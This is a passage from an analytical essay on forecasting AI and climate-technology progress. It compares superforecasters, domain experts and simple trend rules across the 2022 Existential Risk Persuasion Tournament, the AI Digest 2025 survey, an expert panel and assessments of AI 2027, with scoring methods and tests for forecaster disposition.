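in which the two weights need not add up to 1. The group adds nothing if b₂ is zero. They find that the two regressions agree when the forecasts come from well-fitted models, but can disagree when forecasters use their information inefficiently. People surely do, and so do crude rules, so it is worth running both. A group that always says 50% gets no credit in the general version. In the table's example, both weights come out as 1, and the combined forecast r + g − 50 points gives exactly the right probability for all four kinds of benchmark. For probabilities close to 0 or 100%, the analyst can use log-odds instead, as *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) does.

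A positive b₂ means that the group had information the rule didn't use, but that information might be ordinary. If the group answered a month after the rule's cut-off date, it may only have read that month's news. Including a second, better rule in the regression shows whether the group's forecasts still add information.

### Testing for a disposition

When one group beats another, a quick check is to shift all the losing group's forecasts by the same amount and score them again. In the ten-question example, moving Group B's forecasts from 50% to 80% removes Group A's lead.

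This works because a forecaster's average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Adding a constant to every forecast changes only the first part. Any lead that remains after the shift must come from the second part, which depends on how well the forecasts follow the differences between questions. Group C's forecasts average 62%. Shifting B's forecasts to the same average improves B's score from 0.25 to 0.19, but C scores 0.09, so most of C's lead remains.

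The constant can be chosen to match the losing group's average forecast to the winning group's, which uses no outcomes and removes exactly the difference in leaning. It can also be chosen to give the losing group its best possible score, but that requires hindsight and so makes the group look better than it should. This second correction moves B to 80% and cuts C's lead to 0.07. Anyone who uses it should correct the winning group in the same way.

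Adding 30 points to a forecast of 95% would take it above 100%, so when forecasts vary it is better to multiply the odds. Multiplying them by four moves 20% to 50%, 50% to 80% and 95% to 98.7%. The remaining lead has its own standard error, and showing that it has vanished requires an equivalence test.

The second check is to score both groups in a field where progress was slow. If two groups give constant forecasts of p₁ and p₂, and a share r of the questions resolves yes, the first group's lead is

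(p₁ − p₂)(2r − p₁ − p₂)

The lead for Groups A and B reaches zero when 65% of the questions resolve yes. A lead that comes only from disposition should therefore fall steadily from faster fields to slower ones and eventually become negative. A group with insight can keep its lead in all of them, as Group C does.

The 2022 tournament allows a version of this check because it covered both AI and climate technology. The check works best when the same people answered in both fields. If AI researchers answered the AI questions and climate scientists the climate ones, a reversal suggests that experts tend to expect too much of their own subject, but doesn't quite show that these AI researchers do. However, AI researchers who answer both sets may understand AI but guess about hydrogen prices. Slow-moving questions within AI avoid both problems, provided the analyst chooses the topics before seeing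 which ones turned out to be slow.

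## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts forecast the same questions over four months, and it later scored both groups against two mechanical rules. The questions covered topics including AI, which advanced faster than nearly everyone expected, and climate technology, which advanced more slowly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, biological threats or related subjects. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On numerical questions they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to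 the 95th. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament had 172 questions, many of them about the distant future. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

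### People against two algorithms

The study reports accuracy in standard deviations, which show roughly where a score would rank among individual participants. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

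The institute calls the result for experts and superforecasters "performance parity", which is hard to establish with 38 questions. If the differences between two forecasters' squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the true gap between their Brier scores would have to be about 0.09 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a no-change algorithm and an algorithm that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute tested only one trend rule, and a different scale or fitting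 period might have changed the result.

So the participants beat the public by a wide margin but did not beat a rule that predicts nothing will happen. One possible reason is that the public gave higher probabilities to rare events. A forecast of 30% for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 3% has an error of less than 0.001. When few of the events in a set of questions happen, the public's higher probabilities alone could produce a large gap.

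The institute gives a similar reason for the algorithms' success. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. When events are rare, the no-change rule will often beat even an ideal forecaster, especially over a period as short as three years. Suppose ten independent events each have a true probability of 5%, and a forecaster correctly says 5% for all of them. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule scores a perfect 0 and the forecaster scores 0.0025. If one event does happen, the forecaster does better, scoring 0.0925 to the rule's 0.1.

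Forecasters did not beat a no-change rule on the 38 questions together, but that result pools all of these subjects, so it isn't a finding about AI. On the AI questions, a rule that held benchmark scores at their 2022 levels did very poorly.

### The AI questions

The institute singled out four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

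The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome. For a benchmark, this most naturally means the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. The experts' 25% for MMLU would then mean that the actual score was near their 75th percentile. The last column is a test, explained below.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, odds × 3.4 |
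|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 26% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 21% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 7% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 25% |
| Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The experts' forecasts were clearly closer to the outcomes. If each row counts as a yes/no question that resolved yes, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are poor scores, since answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The 80% rule from the ten-question example would have scored 0.04. The no-change rule gives each of these results a probability of zero, so it scores 1, the worst possible.

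These numbers also show how pooling can hide the AI result. The experts beat the no-change rule by an average of 0.42 on the four questions, or about 1.67 in total. If the rule was better by just 0.05 on each of the other 34, it gained 1.70 there and came out ahead overall. (The 0.05 is made up, and the institute's own scoring was different.)

We can't tell from the four questions whether the experts were better informed about AI or only more bullish. All four resolved yes, so there was no discrimination to measure, and whoever gave higher probabilities was bound to score better.

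The last column applies the shift test. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 gives them the same average log-odds as the experts, without using the outcomes. This removes the experts' lead, but it would do so for almost any pair of groups, since raising a forecast always helps when every question resolves yes. The more interesting result is how well one multiplier fits all four rows. The experts' odds were 2.7 times the superforecasters' on MATH and 4.3 times on MMLU, with the other two in between. If the experts had known something special about one of these benchmarks, their forecast for it should stand out, but none does. This pattern fits experts who were just more optimistic than the superforecasters, but it also fits experts who had a sound general reason to expect faster progress on all four benchmarks.

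Scoring the Olympiad question early also favours the bullish group. The question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. The same applies to the tournament's question about when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller. Without the Olympiad, the experts' average is 30% and the superforecasters' is 12%, so the experts' lead doesn't depend on that question.

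The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did, but not faster than past trends suggested. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the default values in an Epoch AI model, which extend historical trends in spending and algorithmic progress.

| Input | Epoch AI's default | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
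| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was well below what Epoch AI estimated developers had already spent on a single training run by 2023. The experts' median matched that 2023 estimate, so in effect they predicted no growth in 2024.

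Epoch AI's values are not a fair baseline, however, because they date from after the tournament and draw on information that the participants didn't have. The spending forecasts also run to 2050, and the trend can't hold that long. At 91% a year, $60 million would become more than a quadrillion dollars by 2050, many times the size of the world economy, so the participants were right to expect slower growth eventually. Still, the comparison suggests that a trend rule written in 2022 would have been more bullish about AI than either group, and more accurate on the AI questions as a result.

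### Climate technology

The experts were again the more optimistic group on climate technology, but this time their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. The forecasts below are medians for 2024. The hydrogen is made with renewable electricity, and a lower price means faster progress. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and Mt stands for million tonnes a year.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
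|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture | 0.60 Mt | 0.32 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

The experts' forecast of the hydrogen price was off by $4 and the superforecasters' by $3. On carbon capture, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts' error was almost twice as large in tonnes, but the two errors are much closer on a ratio scale, because the experts expected about six doublings too many and the superforecasters five. On either scale, the error the groups shared is much larger than the difference between them.

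The no-change rule would have been very accurate on at least the carbon capture question. Unless the amount captured fell between 2022 and 2024, the rule's forecast was between zero and 0.01 Mt, so its error was at most 0.01 Mt. The same rule would have given the worst possible forecasts of the four AI results. Forecasting both fields well required knowing which one was about to advance, and neither group knew this. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

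The superforecasters expected change in both fields, but less than the experts did. Their climate forecast of 0.32 Mt of carbon capture also counts against the idea that they just predict the status quo.

### Reading the two fields together

In all six cases, the experts forecast faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on the climate ones. A general tendency to forecast fast change would produce this pattern. The two groups' near-equal accuracy over all 38 questions is also consistent with such a tendency, but it could have other causes. For example, if both groups gave low probabilities to nuclear and biological events that never happened, those questions would bring their overall scores closer together regardless of their views on technology.

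The experts were on the fast side of the superforecasters in all six cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the cases aren't independent. If they were, and experts were equally likely to be on either side each time, the chance of six on the fast side would be 1 in 64. But the same AI experts answered the AI questions, and anyone who expects better language models will raise several benchmark forecasts at once. The two climate questions have the same problem. It is safer to count two cases, one for each field. Two groups of experts that lean at random will both lean fast a quarter of the time, so the pattern is at most four times as likely if experts share a fast leaning as it is if they don't. This is some evidence of a shared leaning, but a sceptic could reasonably stay unconvinced.

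The institute also presented these six results as surprises. Picking one field where everyone expected too little progress and one where everyone expected too much makes a reversal in accuracy almost automatic, because the group that expected more progress will nearly always be closer in the first and further off in the second. It is more informative that the experts expected more progress than the other group in both fields. A proper check of that pattern would compare the groups' forecasts on all the technology questions, including those that turned out roughly as expected.

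#### Different experts

The study scored experts on questions within their own fields, so the experts who were too optimistic about hydrogen were mostly not the ones who did better on AI. The climate experts' mistakes are therefore not direct evidence about AI researchers.

On the unresolved question of when advanced AI would exist, the superforecasters' median was 2060. The median was 2046 both for the nine AI experts who answered and for all the experts who answered, about two dozen people including those nine. Experts from other fields therefore seem to have leaned the same way about AI without special knowledge of it, as we would expect if the experts shared a disposition. But they may also have listened to the AI experts during four months of discussion, and with only nine AI experts, one or two different participants could have moved that group's median by years.

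#### Choosing a field one believes in

People who think hydrogen will soon be cheap are more likely to build a career on it, just as people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to study it. Experts in every field would then be too optimistic about their own subject, but perhaps fairly realistic about other subjects. This would produce the results in both tables even if experts had no general tendency to expect fast change.

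If AI experts expected fast progress on every AI question, they would have won the contest over AI in this period whether or not they were also optimistic about hydrogen. Their view of hydrogen matters more for predicting how the same people will do on other subjects.

Selection into the tournament may have added to this. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. People who respond to such a notice are probably more impressed by AI's potential than the typical AI researcher. If so, the AI experts' higher forecasts may reflect who volunteered more than what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

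#### Does the leaning hold across questions?

In the tournament's other results, the AI experts generally gave somewhat earlier dates for AI capabilities than superforecasters did, and higher probabilities of large long-run effects, such as very fast economic growth. They put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. These answers seem to reflect a single outlook, which suggests that the experts' leaning was steady enough to count as a disposition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar pattern in a later survey, where people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts.

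However, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A constant leaning should have shown up in both. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to people feeling freer to follow their convictions when nobody will check the answer for decades. But the participants most worried about AI were not necessarily the AI experts, and worrying about a technology is different from expecting high benchmark scores. Neither side changed its views much after four months of argument. That fits firmly held general outlooks better than it fits experts with specific facts to share, because such facts should have persuaded somebody.

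Short-run accuracy didn't settle the argument over long-term risks either, because it was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of every such risk the institute examined.

Another period of fast AI progress adds little evidence about whether AI experts have insight or just tend to predict fast progress. Todd found that superforecasters again underestimated the pace of AI in more recent forecasts, which is expected in either case. The institute has made the tournament's raw forecasts available, so an analyst could test directly for a general tendency to be bullish about technology, without waiting for new outcomes. The test would check whether, among people who answered in both fields, those most bullish about AI were also most bullish about hydrogen and carbon capture.

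The next group of questions resolves in 2030. It again includes the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of direct air capture, which the climate experts got wrong the first time. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

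## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

AI did better than most people expected on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so any rule that predicted rapid progress would have looked good. A survey about 2025 is a harder test of such a rule because its respondents also expected rapid progress, and AI exceeded their forecasts on some benchmarks and fell short on others.

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to forecast the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. It received 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). According to Epoch AI, most respondents had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

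### The median forecast and the gap-closing rule

Four of the benchmarks have scores in per cent: FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified (500 real faults in open-source software), Cybench (40 tasks from professional hacking competitions) and OSWorld (everyday jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document). The table compares the median forecasts with those of a gap-closing rule with f = 0.5, which assumes that half of the distance to 100% closes in a year. The rule's forecasts and all the errors are new calculations from the survey's published figures.

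| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Half-gap rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 67.5% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 62.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 51% | 40.7% |
| Average error, in points | 39.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | |

The no-change rule, which uses the starting scores as its forecasts, was off by 39.9 points on average. The median forecast was off by 10.1 points, a skill score of 0.75 against no change. The half-gap rule, which uses only the starting score, did slightly better than the median forecast, with an average error of 9.6 points. The average error is 9.2 points with f at two-thirds and 16.3 with f at one-third.

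Four benchmarks are far too few to conclude that the half-gap rule and the median forecast are equally accurate. The rule leads by 0.5 points with a standard error of 3.4, and the 90% interval runs from 8.5 points in the rule's favour to 7.6 in the forecasters', so either method could be much better. The comparison also slightly favours the forecasters, because each median combines about 350 answers, while the rule gives a single forecast.

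To see whether the forecasters knew which benchmarks would move fastest, it helps to turn their forecasts into shares of the gap.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap the median forecast closed | Share AI closed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 58% |
| Cybench | 42% | 72% |
| OSWorld | 47% | 64% |
| FrontierMath | 39% | 39% |

The forecasters correctly predicted that FrontierMath would close the least of its gap, and they were almost exactly right about how much. They ranked the other three benchmarks in the reverse of the actual order. The median forecast differed from the half-gap rule in the right direction on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath and in the wrong direction on Cybench and OSWorld, which is about what would be expected by chance. The encompassing test, which checks whether forecasters' disagreements with a rule predict the rule's errors, gives a slope of 0.33 with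 a standard error of 0.81. There is too little data to distinguish useful disagreements from useless ones.

Some respondents explained their reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, they argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly sound and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. This reasoning was specific and plausible, but it seems to have made the forecast worse.

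About 130 to 150 respondents per benchmark also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The rule as written gives no such range. On the five benchmarks in the survey, between 70% and 87% of the respondents' ranges contained the result. A rule would need a set of past errors to produce ranges as good as these, and FrontierMath had no past results from which to calculate them.

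### Which starting score?

The comparison so far relies heavily on hindsight. Nobody registered f = 0.5 in December 2024, and the choice of f determines whether the rule beats the median forecast or loses to it by six points. The starting scores matter about as much.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Starting from those two scores raises the half-gap rule's average error from 9.6 to 12.8 points. Even the best value of f (about 0.64) then gives an average error of 11.5 points, which does not beat the median forecast.

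But 71.7% is a doubtful starting point. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the survey allowed only one. The best eligible score rose from 55% to 62% during December. The Cybench starting score was also out of date. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35% because they did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

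| Starting scores | Half-gap rule's average error |
|---|---|
| As first given to respondents | 9.6 |
| The same, with Cybench at 45% | 8.4 |
| The same as the first row, with o3's 71.7% and 24% | 12.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified 62%, Cybench 45%, OSWorld 24.5%, FrontierMath 24% | 10.3 |

The last row is probably the fairest description of where AI stood when the survey closed, though it doesn't reflect what most respondents knew. In that row, the rule and the median forecast differ by 0.2 points.

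The o3 announcement also makes the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast less impressive. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. The 40% forecast combined two groups with different information, and their errors happened to cancel. An extrapolation rule would have started from 2% before the announcement and 24% after it, giving forecasts about 10 and 21 points too high. The rule was therefore more accurate than the early respondents but less accurate than the late ones, who had seen how big the jump was and did not expect another on the same scale.

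Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. If 66.3% is used, the version with f at two-thirds falls from first to last among the three closest methods, with an error of 10.7 points against 8.1 for the half-gap rule and 8.5 for the median forecast. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome don't measure quite the same thing.

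The survey's fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests models on open-ended machine-learning engineering. A score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts, and higher scores are possible. The record was 0.60, the median forecast was 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13 (on five of the seven tasks). Applying a gap-closing rule here requires choosing a maximum score. The survey's own estimates of the maximum for the seven tasks average 1.82, which gives a half-gap forecast of 1.21. Its organisers elsewhere put the maximum at about 2.0, which gives 1.30. The median forecast was closer to the outcome than either of these.

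### Short timelines and long ones

The survey allows a more direct check on forecasters' disposition. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. If progress in 2025 had been much faster than respondents generally expected, the first group's forecasts should have been clearly more accurate.

Forecasters who gave earlier dates did not score higher on the benchmark questions than those who gave later dates. Epoch AI reports average scores of −0.014 for the earlier group and 0.059 for the later group, where higher is better (p = 0.39 for the difference). This doesn't prove the two groups equal, but the gap is tiny compared with the spread between individuals, whose scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

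The likely reason is that the crowd's median forecast was already about right. AI scored above it on Cybench and OSWorld, fell short of it on SWE-bench Verified and matched it on the other two benchmarks, so forecasters who were more bullish or more bearish than the median gained on some benchmarks and lost on others. Being more bullish than average helps only when the average is too low. It would have helped a great deal in a survey of the general public about the same five benchmarks.

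### A trend forecast from February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a trend rule to forecast performance on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench for January 2026. They published the numbers in advance, so this trend rule for 2025 needs no allowance for hindsight.

Pimpale and colleagues' method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and extends it to the target date. The second fits an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. They compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models. For the best models, the Chatbot Arena method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method based on a composite of benchmark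 scores did slightly better, but many leading models lacked the data it required.

They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumes that a model works with a few simple tools. The "high-elicitation" forecast uses the best publicly reported results, which came from developers who had built elaborate software around the model. The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62% in the best public one.

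| | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Half-gap rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 67.5% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.13 |

(The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified. The figures in the table are from its results.)

The survey asked for the best reported score, so the high-elicitation forecast is the right comparison. That forecast was within one point of the survey median on SWE-bench Verified and within four points on Cybench, and it was slightly closer to the outcome on both. Both the forecast and the median were too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. The median of the 421 responses shows no sign of knowledge about these two benchmarks beyond the trend in published scores.

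The result was reversed on RE-Bench, where the trend forecast of 0.73 was 0.40 too low and the survey median was only 0.03 too low. Part of the difference comes from the data. Pimpale and colleagues had no high-elicitation results for RE-Bench, and the best model in their table scored 0.51, while the survey's respondents started from 0.60. The rest may be due to the respondents' insight. Those with high forecasts argued that the tasks gave fast feedback and suited reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that reasoning models could make their own forecasts too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval was so wide that it would have been hard to miss, and AI passed the score well inside it, a year earlier than expected.

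Little in the backtests suggested that errors would be this large. Some backtests covered periods as short as two months, while the real forecasts covered most of a year.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* covers a broader group than the AI Digest survey, and its forecasts were much lower. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The actual score passed Todd's forecast before the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

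A gap-closing rule that starts from the panel's figure of 19% in mid-April 2025 gives 54%, 70% or 83% for September 2026, with f at one-third, one-half and two-thirds respectively. All three are too low, but far closer to the actual result than 32%. A linear trend is little use here because the record had jumped once and otherwise barely moved. A line through 2% and 19% reaches about 86% at the end of 2026 if the 2% is dated to the benchmark's launch in November 2024, and exceeds 100% if it is dated to mid-December.

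The groups still differed in the panel's first rounds, when 23% of experts but only 6% of the public expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competition programming benchmark, at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in every group, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panelists expected people to be doing about 4% of their work with AI's help at the end of 2025. The latest figure they had was 4.1%, so this was in effect a no-change forecast, and the actual share was 5.7%.

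AI experts did not always make high forecasts either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. At the base rate for the Millennium Prize Problems, 4% a year, there is an even chance that someone, human or AI, will solve another by around the end of 2041. The two questions aren't identical, but the researchers were evidently not following a rule of always predicting fast progress.

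#### Time horizons in spring 2026

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task, on METR's time-horizon measure, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The table extends that record at the three doubling times METR had already published. Those doubling times are for 50% reliability, so the table assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same pace. The panel's medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

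| | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Every group's median forecast was below the slowest of the three trends. The medians imply doubling times of 216 days for experts, 209 for superforecasters and 255 for the public. The trend forecasts are, if anything, too low, because they measure growth from 20 April, when the record-holding model was no longer new.

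On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two forecasts. Even if the horizon doubles only every 196 days from there, it will reach about seven hours by the end of the year. The final result isn't known yet, but the median forecasts will be too low unless progress nearly stopped in May. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

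Forecasts of faster progress were available before the question opened. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, lowered their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Starting from 1.5 hours, that gives between 5.4 and 6.4 hours at the end of the year.

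The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes one and a quarter doublings. For the experts' median date of 2030 to fit their forecast for 2026, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than two years. No published METR trend was close to that slow. Medians from two questions needn't describe any one person's view, but the group seems to have followed the slowest available trend for eight months and then expected progress to slow sharply.

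In 2022, superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did on every AI benchmark. In spring 2026, their median forecast was marginally higher than the experts' for the end of the year and two years earlier for the 8-hour horizon. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months the most. That may be true of their earlier forecasts but no longer describe how they lean, since a group's bias can be consistent across questions and still change from year to year.

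### Forecasts that were too fast

The highest forecast is not always the most accurate, even if every group of forecasters tends to underestimate progress, as *AI 2027* shows. This scenario, published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicts in detail how AI would advance to superhuman ability by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events moved relative to the scenario. In early 2026, the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. That figure averages over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

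The largest overshoot was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. If "mid-2025" means four months after publication, the prediction matches a gap-closing rule with f at about 0.85. On the AI Digest survey's four percentage benchmarks, that value produces an average error of 20.3 points, which is larger than the error from any of the three values tried earlier and twice that of the median forecast. The error on FrontierMath is 45 points, because the rule raises a score of 2% to 85%.

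The same f of 0.85 predicted far too much progress on FrontierMath for one year but was almost exactly right over the following period. Starting from 19% in April 2025, it gives 94.5% for September 2026, and the actual score was 94%. Anyone who used 2025 to choose f would have picked a half or two-thirds and predicted too little progress for 2026.

Assessments of *AI 2027* have moved in the same direction. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A forecast made in early 2026 by slowing the scenario to 65% of its pace would therefore have been slightly too low for the summer. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is right, the speed-up in AI research that comes from AI itself is five months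 ahead of the scenario.

Two details complicate the verdict that *AI 2027* was too fast. First, its authors chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a low score for the scenario doesn't translate directly into a low score for their beliefs. Second, the result on METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

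Todd judges that company leaders were also too optimistic, though only a little. He suggests that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected within six would have done pretty well. This is nearly a mechanical rule, and in the units used for *AI 2027*, it means that progress ran at between a third and all of the pace the leaders described. A rule that used the middle of that range would be worth registering for the next 18 months. As a description of the last 18 months, the range has the usual defect that Todd chose it after seeing the results.

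### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Revenue is the one subject on which even very bullish forecasts were usually too low. AI Digest asked survey respondents to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income projected over a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure, and the actual total was $30.4 billion.

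The starting figure contributed to the error because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and revenue then grew to about 4.8 times that amount. An always-fast rule that tripled the true figure would have forecast $19.2 billion, and one that quadrupled it would still have been $5 billion short.

Forecasts continued to underestimate AI revenue in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario therefore underestimated revenue, although it had overestimated progress on software benchmarks. A trend rule that repeats 2025's growth gives about $145 billion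 for the original three companies at the end of 2026. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, and he thinks it may turn out to be too high, which would be rare for a revenue forecast.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as yes, which gives the respondents a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50% each time, while the 80% rule from the ten-question example scores 0.04. The yes on weapons is contestable, because Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved after OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025. Without the weapons question, the respondents score 0.14. There are only two or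 three questions and all of them came out yes, so a rule that always gives a high probability was bound to score well.

A rule that tripled every figure would have done worse than the no-change rule on the survey's last question, which asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been 0.45% over most of 2024, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The no-change rule missed by less than 0.2 points, while tripling would have given 1.35%. The median forecast was 2%, about three times the outcome, although the same forecasters had underestimated the AI companies' revenue by half.

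## What it shows when a rule matches the winning group

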